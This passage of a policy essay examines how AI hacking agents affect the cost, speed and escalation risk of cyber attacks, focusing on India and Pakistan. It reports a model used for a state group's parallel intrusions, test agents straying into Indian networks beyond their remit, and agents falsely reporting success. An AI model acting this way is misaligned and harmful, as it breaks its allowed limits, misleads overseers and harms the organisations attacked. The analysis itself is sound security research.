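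It is harder to say how much cheaper a whole operation becomes, because estimates of what offensive operations cost differ by a factor of a million, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025). State hackers also need things that a cheaper agent doesn't supply, including networks of computers that hide where an attack comes from and knowledge of the target, such as which substation feeds an air base.

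### Elapsed time

The clearest evidence on speed comes from advisory CIAD-2026-0049, which CERT-In, India's national computer emergency team, published in its *Advisories* on 15 October 2026. It describes criminals who used freely available agent software to attack Indian organisations for money. The time between getting into a network and doing the final damage fell from days to a few hours. Several agents worked in parallel, for hours or days at a stretch. When victims didn't fully clean up their systems, the attackers returned within days and attacked on a larger scale.

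CERT-In also warned about AI companies' own agents, which had strayed into Indian systems during tests. In both kinds of case, the affected organisations learned of the intruders from CERT-In or from the companies whose agents were responsible, rather than noticing them on their own.

Staff who come to work on Monday may catch an intruder who needs days to do damage, but one who needs three hours can start on Saturday night and finish before anybody looks. This speed makes defence harder, but it applies only to the last part of an attack. These criminals wanted money and could take it from whichever organisation was easy to enter. A state that wants to shut down a particular radar on a particular day must first get into that radar's network, and CERT-In's figure does not cover that stage.

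This is one reason pre-positioning would still matter to a state with fast agents. A government that already has access when a crisis begins could do damage within hours of deciding to, while one that starts without access might get lucky, or might still be looking for a way in when a conflict as short as the one in May 2025 ends.

### More targets, less skill

A human hacker can keep only a few intrusions in mind. Claude worked on several of GTG-1002's targets at once, keeping a separate record for each and resuming work after gaps of days. It also documented its work as it went, so operators could hand a target over to colleagues without a long briefing.

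This kind of capacity took time to show up in crime figures. In September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but no one had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency attributes this to criminals combining cheap models with agent software built for security testing, which is now widely available (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

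The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing previously out of reach. CERT-In also found conventional weaknesses behind every incident it examined, and GTG-1002 relied mostly on standard testing programs. So far, agents have given people who could already hack more speed and volume, more than new kinds of attack. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly forecasts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but won't change their goals much.

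According to AISI, the best models in 2023 could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require ten years or more. A group with modest abilities can now get some of that expertise from AI, which matters most for hacktivists and other proxies. The people in charge still have to judge which targets are worth attacking and what would happen if an attack succeeded.

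The gains are also uneven within hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a software flaw from building a working exploit, which uses the flaw to break in. On the benchmarks that Epoch AI combined, which mostly measure exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (with a plausible range of three to thirteen). Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear, because earlier models were already good at it.

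### Does this favour attackers or defenders?

Strategists care about the offence–defence balance because it affects how tempting an attack is. A new technology that helps attackers more than defenders gives each side more reason to strike. An old rule of thumb for land war is that an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender. Scholars have argued for decades about whether attackers have the advantage in computer networks, as many people believe.

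Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, then asked how AI might affect each. He concluded in April 2025 that there was no single answer. Evidence since then gives some indication of how much weight individual arguments deserve.

Defenders control their own networks, so they can remove old software and give AI full access to look for holes before attackers do. AISI spent two weeks testing its own research platform with frontier models, and found and fixed several real problems, including one that let an intruder impersonate other users. Companies using Mythos Preview did this on a larger scale. According to Epoch AI, the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.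 Some of the increase probably reflects extra spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use. In curl, a very heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw.

Another argument for the defence is that an attacker has to get past every obstacle and may be noticed at each one. An agent that gets each step of a 32-step attack right 98% of the time, and can't retry, finishes only about half its attempts. If defenders also had a 5% chance of spotting it at every step, they would stop about four in five of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Small gains in reliability make a big difference, though. At 99.5% a step, the agent would finish about 85% of its attempts on an unmonitored network. The defenders' advantage also depends on somebody monitoring the network, and the Indian organisations in CERT-In's advisory didn't notice anything.

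Attackers have an advantage over defenders because only one attempt has to succeed, and AI agents increase that advantage by lowering the cost of each attempt. If a hacker has a one-in-ten chance against each of 30 unrelated targets, the chance of getting into at least one is about 96%. That helps a criminal, or a spy service that would be happy with access to any of several ministries. It helps much less against one particular well-defended target, because repeated attempts on the same target tend to fail for the same reason.

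Defence also has to be reliable. A power company can't let an agent change its control system freely when one mistake could cut off power to a city, whereas a criminal whose agent breaks something loses very little. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers and that attacks would probably grow as a result. A state attacker falls somewhere in between, because its agent's mistakes could also harm it if it wants to spy unnoticed or send a limited message.

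My reading of these arguments would be too neat if it ignored who the defender is.

AI is helping big software makers, some of which now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, according to Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne also expects attackers to exploit old, tolerated weaknesses on a far greater scale, which would hurt organisations that are slow to install fixes. These probably include the town council and the nursing college whose websites hackers defaced in May 2025. Neither government is likely to go to war over attacks on such organisations, and the public record does not show whether either country's military networks and grid operators are also slow to install fixes.

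### How soon smaller states get these tools

Anthropic could stop GTG-1002 because the group was using Anthropic's own service. The company detected the activity, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts. An intelligence agency would rather not depend on a foreign company that can monitor it and cut off its access. Open-weight models remove that problem because anyone can download them, modify them and run them on private computers. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

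In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, roughly matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on cyber ranges.

A test later that month suggested that the newest closed models might be widening their lead. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones and finished one attempt in ten, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 never achieved full control, while the best American models did so on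 about 20.

Moonshot closed much of that distance within months. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

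If the trend holds, open-weight models could match GPT-6 Astra, which was in use by September 2026, between about January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a handful of models, and a developer could decide not to publish the weights of a model this good at hacking.

Kimi K3 is too large for an amateur to run on a good gaming computer, but a government with a few racks of AI servers could run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. The licence allows people to use, modify and distribute the model, though a stricter licence would probably not deter an intelligence agency.

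India and Pakistan could both download the same model on the same day. Pakistan, with the smaller economy, might gain more as an attacker, because the model would let it do more with few experts and India has more computers to attack. But defenders have a chance to use closed models in the months before a capability becomes freely available. How much either country benefits from that depends on whether its ministries and power companies can get access to those models and how quickly they fix the vulnerabilities the models find.

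## Whether cyber attacks lead to military escalation

Governments have so far almost never answered cyber attacks with military force. If they tended to, cheaper and faster hacking would be very dangerous between nuclear-armed rivals. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, knew of no case in which one state had used force in reply to another state's cyber attack, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 did not produce one. Optimists and pessimists both accept this finding but disagree about whether it will hold if attacks become more damaging or much more frequent, or if two states are already close to war.

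### What rival states have done

Political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness have built a dataset of hacking operations between rival states. Each operation may include thousands of attacks. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, Valeriano and Jensen examined 272 operations from 2000 to 2016 and found that 89, about a third, drew a cyber reply within a year. Of these replies, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website, and 25 of the other 35 were American counterattacks on Russian and Chinese hackers. Replies were seldom more severe than the original attack. Only 11 of the 272 operations won even a temporary concession, and all 11 were combined with other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats.

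The team later announced a larger version at the Modern War Institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point. It covers 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, of which 61% were espionage, 28% were simple disruption and 10.7% were more serious attempts to degrade or destroy the target's systems. The severity scale runs from one, for probing a network, to ten, for an attack that kills a great many people, and no incident scored above six.

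The data cover governments' responses to theft, nuisance and moderate damage. They include no cyber attack that killed hundreds of people or left a large city without power for weeks, so they are not direct evidence of how a government would respond to one.

Two explanations also fit the same data. Governments may regard hacking as a lesser offence than bombing, whatever damage it does, or hackers may have deliberately stopped short of anything that would provoke a missile strike. *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) lists deterrence and unspoken bargaining among the reasons why rivals stay below a certain level. If that is the main reason, restraint depends on attackers who know roughly where the limit is and can control what their tools do. An AI agent that damages the wrong system, or a hacktivist who has a capable agent and doesn't care about the limit,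 could end that restraint. The dataset offers little evidence on this because it leaves out attacks by criminals and independent groups, and so would omit most of what the hacktivists did in May 2025.

Hacking might also make a war that has already started more violent. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2017) tested this with records of cyber attacks and physical violence from the conflict in Ukraine, and used Syria's civil war as a second case. In Ukraine, the cyber attacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and hackers on both sides struggled to react to battlefield events. In Syria, the timing of cyber attacks was unrelated to the fighting. Kostyuk and Zhukov concluded that cyber attacks were "not (yet) effective" for coercion in war. They were right to add "yet", since AI agents could remove handicaps such as slow reaction.

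Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a better test of what hacking can do. A Carnegie Endowment study by Jon Bateman found that Russian cyber attacks may have helped modestly in the initial invasion but did negligible damage afterwards.

The usual example of a military response to hacking is Israel's May 2019 air strike on a building in Gaza where, Israel said, Hamas hackers worked. It is weak evidence that cyber attacks cause escalation, because Israel was already bombing Gaza in response to rocket fire. Hamas is also not a state, and according to Healey and Jervis, the Israeli army gave a warning, so the building was empty. The strike is evidence that a government may bomb hackers when it has little to fear from the people it is bombing, but it is weaker evidence about rivals such as India and Pakistan, which have a great deal to fear from each other.

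### What people choose in experiments

Nobody has seen a government respond to a truly destructive cyber attack, so researchers have asked people how they would respond to hypothetical ones. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published the best-known experiment in 2019. They described attacks to members of the American public, varying the means but not the damage. One person might read that hackers had destroyed a power plant, and another that a conventional attack had. Respondents thought the cyber attack less severe and were much less willing to answer it with force. Kreps and Schneider call this a firebreak, a sharp gap between hacking and physical force that people are reluctant to cross.

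The reason for this gap is unclear. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of support for retaliation, cyber terrorism and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects on people, so indifference probably doesn't explain it. Some people may oppose retaliation because they expect to lose. The Washington Post reported on a survey of about 1,000 people, many of whom opposed even digital retaliation for a cyber attack as damaging as an air strike. The researchers attributed this partly to a fear that the United States would suffer more in a long exchange because it depends more on the internet than its adversaries do.

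Other studies had similar results. In *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), an article on the political-science blog The Monkey Cage, about 52% of 800 online respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted to go on the offensive. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) drew on simulations and surveys and described cyber operations as an "offramp" for leaders under pressure. *How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from an experimental wargame.

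In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed 2,028 people television news reports of cyber and conventional terror attacks. Cyber attacks produced strong support for military retaliation only when they killed people. The firebreak between cyber attacks and war therefore seems more likely to hold after an attack that ruins a power plant than after one that kills patients by cutting a hospital's power.

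Most of these respondents were ordinary people answering in calm conditions, and many were American. An Indian prime minister who has just lost 26 civilians to gunmen and has aircraft in the air is under different pressures. But public opinion still matters to that prime minister, and it is easier to do nothing when the public isn't demanding missile strikes in response to hacking.

### Why governments held back, and what AI changes

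Scholars have offered several reasons for the restraint, and AI agents do not weaken them all.

Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue that offensive cyber operations are poor tools of escalation, partly because a suitable one may not be ready when a sudden crisis breaks out. AI agents weaken this constraint most, because they speed up the work inside a network. This mainly helps a state that broke in before the crisis, whose leaders will have a cyber option that leaders in earlier crises often lacked.

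Uncertain results have also made planners cautious. An attack may fail, or it may work once and reveal the vulnerability it used, which the enemy can then fix. Governments therefore have reason to save a good attack for a real emergency. If AI agents can find new vulnerabilities quickly, governments have less reason to save each one. But agents' false reports of success add to the uncertainty.

Failed cyber attacks rarely cause escalation. Attacks that do more damage than intended are more dangerous. In 2017 Russian hackers released NotPetya, malware that was aimed at Ukraine but damaged companies around the world, though no government responded with force. An AI agent might avoid such accidents by checking each machine before it acts, which NotPetya, a self-spreading program, did badly. But an officer who supervises fifty agents will check each one less carefully than an officer who runs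 one operation by hand.

Secrecy lets both sides back down. The attacker can deny responsibility, and the victim can stay silent to avoid a public demand for revenge. Secrecy is becoming harder for governments to keep because private companies now detect many campaigns and publish what they find. Healey and Jervis think that once a serious attack becomes public, leaders may have to respond forcefully.

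Secrecy can also cause trouble. Healey and Singh point out that an attack that shocks the public may be a proportionate response to an earlier operation that only a few officials know about. They also worry that if a reply comes after a long delay, the side it hits may not connect it to its own earlier attack. AI agents could shorten the delay, but they could also produce so many overlapping operations that nobody can tell which one was a reply to which.

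Cyber operations can also give leaders an alternative to bombing. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people and allowed a cyber attack on Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond violently. Valeriano and Jensen cite another case, in which a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane and a wave of junk traffic then hit Turkish banks and government websites. Even Stuxnet fits this pattern, according to Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence*, because Israel was then demanding a conventional strike on the same Iranian plant.

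AI probably makes cyber attacks more useful as an alternative to military force, since more governments will have a credible cyber option at short notice. Pakistan, for example, could respond to an Indian air strike by disrupting a port's computers rather than by firing missiles. But this limits escalation only if India regards the disruption as less serious than a missile strike. That condition would fail if an AI agent shut down the port for a month when Pakistan had intended to close it for an afternoon.

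The small and reversible effects of past cyber attacks are probably the most important reason for restraint. If AI makes cyber attacks as destructive as bombs and as hard to recover from, most of the evidence for restraint becomes less relevant, because it comes from those milder attacks.

### Whether AI-enabled attacks rival physical ones

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that this is happening. The two lead authors work for Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking agents, and Cisco, which sells network security, so both employers benefit if governments take the threat seriously. The researchers agree that hacking was a weak weapon in the past. They reviewed earlier wars and found that cyber attacks helped only when the attacker was much stronger than the victim, as in Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, and that even then soldiers decided the outcome.

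Bahrami and colleagues define a strategic cyber weapon by three properties. It must be fast, meaning that it works soon after a leader orders it. It must be intense enough to threaten something a whole country depends on, such as the power supply or the banks. And the attacker must control it, meaning that they can use it repeatedly and change other states' behaviour by having it. Human hackers could not manage all three. Lennart Maschmeyer, a scholar of cyber conflict, calls this the subversive trilemma, in which a gain in speed, intensity or control usually reduces the other two. Bahrami and colleagues think that an AI agent could escape the trade-off, or at least soften it, by constantly watching a target and finding a new way in whenever an old one closes. They admit that how far it can do so is an empirical question.

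One argument against treating cyber attacks as reversible is that attackers may cause damage faster than victims can repair it. Suppose that AI agents knock out 12 electricity substations a day and engineers can restore 10. Each outage is temporary, but after 30 days 60 substations are out of service, and the country is no better off than if someone had bombed them. The agents might also corrupt the backups over several weeks, so that engineers who restore a system restore the damage too.

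Some of the damage could be physical. In the Aurora test of 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton generator by manipulating the switches that connect it to the grid. That test used a special setup and had a single target, but Bahrami and colleagues imagine AI agents doing something similar across a whole region. They note that a replacement for a very large transformer can take between 18 months and three years to arrive.

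The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the attacker can keep going. If engineers in the example cut off the agents after five days, only ten substations are still out, and crews can restore them in a day. Bahrami and colleagues say that Ukraine recovered quickly from the Russian cyberattacks at the start of the 2022 invasion. Part of the reason is that attackers lose access by using it. Agents that could replace access as fast as they lost it would change the result, but nobody has shown this against a power grid whose operators were fighting back.

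No one can yet put real numbers into the comparison, either. Bahrami and colleagues propose using AI benchmarks to measure attack speed, but a benchmark score is usually the share of test problems that a model solves, and no one knows how to convert that into substations per day. Their argument that benchmarks can make AI look weaker than it is has better support. In one comparison they cite, an AI system placed second against ten human professionals in a search for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Models have improved a good deal since the paper appeared in March 2026.

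There is less evidence from actual operations than the paper's title suggests. Bahrami and colleagues rate a Russian, a Chinese and an Israeli campaign on speed, intensity and control, and consider only two of the nine ratings "demonstrated", both for Israel. Their highest rating for control is "emerging", for Israel's attacks on Iran, which had no confirmed effect on Iran's behaviour. They acknowledge that there is no complete public example of a strategic cyber campaign that used AI.

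Bahrami and colleagues attribute to Israel two attacks on Iran's network of more than 4,300 petrol stations. The first shut about 80% of the stations in October 2021, and the second shut about 70% in December 2023, after Iran had had two years to prepare. The 2021 attack came before AI agents. For the later attacks, the paper has evidence that Israel used AI to process intelligence and choose targets, but not that agents broke in or maintained access. The paper therefore shows that a skilled state can hit the same national system twice, but not that AI made this possible.

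These attacks are also evidence against the idea that damage on this scale leads to war. The paper lists no Iranian military reply to the petrol station attacks, or to a 2022 attack on a steel mill that spilled molten metal and started a fire. Hackers wiped data at an Iranian bank in June 2025, but Israel had started bombing Iran four days earlier, so Iran already had better reasons to fire missiles. But Iran was much weaker than Israel and had no nuclear weapons, so its restraint may be a poor guide to what a nuclear-armed state would tolerate.

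A cyber attack might not provoke the same response as an attack by other means that does equal damage. Kreps and Schneider's respondents treated a cyber attack as less serious even when it destroyed the same power plant. Official policy may treat cyber attacks more seriously. In 2022 the United States refused to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, citing non-nuclear capabilities that could inflict "strategic-level damage" on it and its allies. Bahrami and colleagues see this as a sign that non-nuclear weapons are approaching strategic importance. The US wording could cover cyber attacks, though it doesn't single them out.

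### Peacetime and crisis

Healey and Jervis accept almost all the evidence for restraint but still worry about escalation. Most of that evidence comes from the decades after the Cold War, when the major powers seldom came close to fighting one another. Healey and Jervis think cyber operations relieve pressure in relatively peaceful times but may increase it in an acute crisis. They think this probably applies to India and Pakistan as well as to the United States and its rivals.

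Cyber attacks could still lead to military escalation. Hacking could start a crisis, because states have become steadily more aggressive online. The main US cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, and dozens of other countries have created cyber commands. A crisis could also begin over something else, such as a border dispute or a terrorist attack, and leaders might then use their most damaging cyber weapons, which they had kept in reserve.

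Healey and Jervis call their third mechanism the escalation inversion, and it is the most relevant to crisis stability. Once war looks likely, each side may think it will do better by attacking the other's networks first. An attacker who waits may lose access to an enemy network, because the enemy may find the intruder or update the software. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to open a conflict with a major attack on computers and satellites "are enormous". These incentives exist as long as leaders believe such an attack would work, even if they are wrong.

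Restraint could make escalation more likely. Healey and Jervis argue that if Americans are unwilling to go to war over a cyber attack, as Kreps and Schneider's survey suggests, an adversary may conclude that it can safely launch one. They think a nervous government might take that risk when war seems close, because the attack seems too mild to start one. But a victim that has just lost its radar or military communications may see the attack as serious.

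AI could strengthen or weaken an intruder's temptation to use access to a network before losing it. If defenders use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities faster, intruders would lose access sooner and have more reason to use it at once. An attacker whose AI agents can always find another way in has less need to hurry. The temptation would probably be strongest with well-guarded military networks, where access is hardest to replace.

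The argument rests mostly on theory and on analogies to Pearl Harbor and the mobilisation timetables of 1914, and recent wars have only partly tested it. States now often combine hacking with conventional attacks. A January 2026 SIPRI paper names three cases, which are Ukraine, the India–Pakistan fighting and Israel's June 2025 campaign against Iran. In all three, the known cyber attacks accompanied military decisions that leaders had made for other reasons, and nobody has identified one that turned a crisis into a war. However, the India–Pakistan case is weak evidence against Healey and Jervis, because there is no sign that either side's hackers could have blinded the other's air defences.

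Survey experiments are also limited as evidence about cyber attacks that accompany conventional ones. Respondents judge a cyber attack by itself, whereas a general who loses a radar while enemy drones are in the air sees both as parts of one attack. *The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict*, a chapter in the book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, argues that the risk of escalation is greatest when cyber operations seem to affect a state's ability to fight. The chapter's scenarios are hypothetical, and it advises caution about them because such operations are difficult and usually have limited effects. AI weakens the first of these reasons by making the operations less difficult.

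### Whether more attacks add up to more risk

Many cyber attacks together might be dangerous even if each one is very unlikely to start a war. AI agents make attacks on that scale plausible because each attempt would take little effort.

If each operation independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of provoking a military response, the chance that at least one of n operations does so is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. This is about 1.5% for 150 operations and about 78% for 15,000.

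The first difficulty is that nobody knows p, the chance that a cyber incident is met with force. If none of the 433 incidents in the larger dataset was met with force, that is strong evidence that p is below 1 in 100, because at that rate there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing no forceful response. It is weak evidence about smaller values, because the chance of seeing no forceful response would be about 65% if p were 1 in 1,000 and about 96% if it were 1 in 10,000. The record is compatible with a risk ten times higher than the one in the example, or with no risk at all.

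The formula also assumes that each operation carries its own separate chance of escalation, but governments respond to a whole campaign or to a rival's behaviour over several months. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving India a reason to use force, the 200,000 attempts on its electricity system that it reported in May 2025 would be expected to give it about 20 such reasons, but as far as anyone knows, none of them did.

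The result depends heavily on how the operations are connected. These are the chances of at least one military response under four assumptions:

| Assumption | 150 operations | 15,000 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation has a separate 1 in 10,000 chance | 1.5% | 78% |
| The victim makes one decision for every 50 operations, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each time | 0.03% | 3% |
| The chance per operation is 1 in 1,000 in a crisis year, which is one year in ten, and zero in other years | 1.4% | 10% |
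| Victims get used to hacking, so the chance per operation falls a hundredfold when the number rises a hundredfold | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The third row is closest to Healey and Jervis's view. The average chance per operation is still 1 in 10,000, but the danger falls entirely in the crisis years. Over all years, the risk from 15,000 operations is 10% rather than 78%, but by the formula, a military response is almost certain in a crisis year. That probability is too high for the reasons already given. Still, a government that wanted to reduce the risk would do better to restrain its hackers for two weeks of a crisis than to cut their work by a tenth all year.

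States seem to get used to small attacks. Indian officials treated nearly all the incidents they recorded in 2025 as technical matters. In the 1990s, intrusions that now seem trivial alarmed the Pentagon, and governments have raised their threshold for concern since then. If AI agents deface websites and steal files a hundred times as often, governments will probably raise it further.

Getting used to small cyber attacks does not protect rivals from the rare operation that goes badly wrong. If one operation in 1,000 does serious unintended damage, 150 operations have about a 14% chance of causing at least one such accident, and 15,000 would cause about 15 on average. Most would hit a company or a town and draw no military response. The dangerous ones would hit a hospital, a dam or an air-defence network while both armies were already on alert. For nuclear-armed rivals, the number of these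 dangerous accidents matters much more than the total number of attacks.

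## Whether faster attacks shorten the time leaders have to decide

Leaders can handle a blinded radar or a hospital without power more safely if they have time to find out what happened. Some writers expect technology to take that time away. *Supremacy by Accelerated Warfare through the Comprehension Barrier and Beyond* (2018) makes the strongest claim, predicting that the shrinking time frames of cyber conflict "will disallow any significant human deliberation". Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, is more measured and expects AI-enabled warfare of every kind to compress the time available for human judgment.

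The argument applies to hacking only if three claims are true: AI makes attacks faster, leaders have to respond before they know what happened, and hurried responses are more likely to escalate. The second claim matters most, because even an extremely fast attack can leave its victim a month to think.

### Three clocks

Three periods are worth measuring separately. Attack time is how long the attacker needs to do the damage. Evidence time is how long the victim needs to learn what broke, whether someone broke it deliberately, and who did it. Decision time is how long leaders can wait before the delay causes an irreversible loss.

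Leaders have to act without the evidence they need when collecting it takes longer than the time they have to decide. A faster attack affects this only if it brings the deadline forward or makes the evidence slower to collect.

A leader who wants to act before a ballistic missile lands has to decide while it is in the air, which between India and Pakistan means about five to seven minutes. A cyber attack on a bank has usually done its damage by the time a minister hears of it, and retaliating quickly would not undo that damage. The minister therefore has no less time to decide if the hackers took ten minutes than if they took ten days.

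### Preparation is the slow part

AI agents have shortened attacks, in some criminal cases cutting the time between break-in and damage from days to hours. But the part of an attack that the victim notices was already quick. A flood of junk traffic or a command to wipe a disk takes effect almost at once. Lohn reviews 48 features of cyber conflict compiled by Healey, Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog, including that it moves at network speed tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels.

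Cyberattacks are slow because they take preparation. *Conceptualization and cases of study on cyber operations* (2021) quotes a researcher named Schulze, who points out that an army has to aim a conventional weapon only once, while hackers have to keep hidden access to a system for as long as they may want to attack it. Recruiting an insider to get that access can take years, according to *Cyberwar Strategy and Tactics* (2024), so a state that starts after a crisis has begun may gain access too late to use it.

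Suppose an intrusion into a military network takes 90 days. Hackers spend 30 of those days on work that AI agents can do ten times faster, and 60 waiting for things that agents barely affect, such as an officer connecting an infected laptop. Agents would cut the total to 63 days. If hackers using agents had started on 22 April 2025, the day of the Pahalgam attack, they would have been ready on 24 June, more than six weeks after the ceasefire between India and Pakistan.

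Those numbers are invented, and many targets are easier than that. For easier targets, the relevant period may be the 15 days between the Pahalgam attack and India's first strikes, which is a long time for an AI agent working on a poorly guarded network. Victims would also have less chance of catching such a quick intrusion before the fighting started, so their leaders would be less likely to get an early warning while the situation was still fairly calm.

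### Most cyber attacks leave time to wait

If hackers disable a government website, leaders who wait a day to respond go roughly a day without the site, and retaliating wouldn't restore it any sooner. Public anger can also create a deadline, since a prime minister who seems passive may lose support, but political deadlines are flexible. After the Pahalgam attack in 2025, the Indian government was under intense pressure to retaliate, yet it waited 15 days before launching strikes on Pakistan.

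The delay probably saved lives too. In his Stimson Center paper, Clary cites reports that Pakistani authorities reduced the number of people in buildings India might attack.

Responses came faster once the fighting started. Pakistan appears to have sent its first wave of drones on the night of 7–8 May, most of a day after India's opening strikes, although its military denied sending them. India attacked Pakistani air-defence sites the next morning. On 10 May Pakistan announced its retaliation less than three hours after the first explosion at Nur Khan, an air base near its capital. The gap between an attack and the response had fallen from 15 days to under three hours, with no known help from AI hacking. The intensity of the fighting seems to affect decision time far more than the speed of any cyber intrusion does.

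### Where waiting is dangerous

Leaders have to hurry when hackers break the equipment that would reveal or stop the next attack. An air-defence commander whose radar fails during a raid cannot wait for a forensic report, because missiles may arrive in minutes. The commander would face the same deadline without the hack, but the hack leaves them with less information and means they need longer to find out what is happening.

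India used drones to attack Pakistan's air-defence radars on 8 and 9 May 2025. Clary notes that each radar destroyed would have made Indian aircraft safer in any later, larger round of fighting. India described its first such attack as a reply in the same domain and of the same intensity. Pakistan had denied sending drones, so the reply looked to its public like new aggression. Pakistan's military spokesman said India had "lost the plot".

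A hacked radar could cause the same dispute with less evidence to settle it, because anyone can photograph drone debris but a specialist has to find the traces of malicious software. Until then, the radar failure could be a fault, jamming or the start of an air raid.

Losing early-warning sensors is especially dangerous. In a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer consider a hypothetical AI-assisted cyber attack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. They think the risk is greatest for states such as Russia and the United States, which can launch within minutes of a warning. States that store warheads away from their missiles, as India mostly does, have more time to discover a mistake.

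When military communications fail, decisions pass to local officers. A general who cannot reach a brigade cannot ask whether it is under attack, and the brigade's commander cannot ask for orders. Governments prepare for this by giving local officers authority in advance. After the ceasefire, according to PIB, India authorised all its field commanders to take appropriate action against violations. If hackers then cut the links between those commanders and Delhi, a colonel might decide what counted as a violation.

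### An invented attack on a real night

Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff (2026), in *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor*, call the fighting of May 2025 an "88-hour war". PTC News puts the first Indian strikes at around 1:05 a.m. Indian time on 7 May, about 88 hours before 5 p.m. on 10 May, when the two armies had agreed to stop.

The last night is the best test of the speed argument. The real events below come from Clary's paper and Reuters' *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink with U.S.-brokered ceasefire* (2025), for which Shah, Shahzad and colleagues interviewed 14 people, including American, Indian and Pakistani officials. The right-hand column is fiction, and supposes that hackers working for India already had access to a Pakistani air-defence centre and used it at 1 a.m. to blank the screens that combine its radar pictures. All times are Pakistani, half an hour behind India's.

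| Time | What happened | Invented cyber attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 p.m., 9 May | | A human team would have to start now |
| 12:50 a.m., 10 May | | AI agents could start now |
| 1:00 | | The screens go blank |
| After 1:10 | Missile attacks on Indian air bases, according to India; Pakistan says it fired only after India struck | Engineers look for a fault |
| About 1:45 | Pakistan's military spokesman alleges that India has fired six missiles that fell inside India | Engineers restart the system; the attackers shut it down again |
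| 2:09 | First explosion at Nur Khan | The commander cannot see whether more missiles are coming |
| After 3:00 | Pakistan confirms strikes on three air bases | |
| By 5:00 | Pakistan announces its retaliation | |
| About 7:00 | Officials say the prime minister has called a meeting of the authority that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons | Engineers find malicious software |
| About 8:00 | The United States says its secretary of state has spoken to Pakistan's army chief | |
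| About 10:30 | Pakistan's defence minister says no such meeting has been scheduled | |
| 4:30 p.m. | The ceasefire takes effect | Investigators are still working out who did it |

In this scenario, Pakistan's leaders decide to retaliate about two hours before their engineers can tell them that the failure was deliberate. This is the situation people fear from faster attacks, but the leaders would face it whether the hackers were people who needed three hours or AI agents that needed ten minutes, because the commander would see the same things after 1 a.m.

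The agents' speed does help in two other ways. India can order the attack at 12:50 in response to something that just happened, instead of planning it the evening before. The agents can also break the system again as soon as engineers restore it, which keeps the commander blind for longer and would worry a defender more than a fast first attack.

The same attack on 28 April would have been much less dangerous. Pakistan expected an Indian strike by then, so its generals would have been alarmed, but no missiles were in the air and the engineers would have finished by morning.

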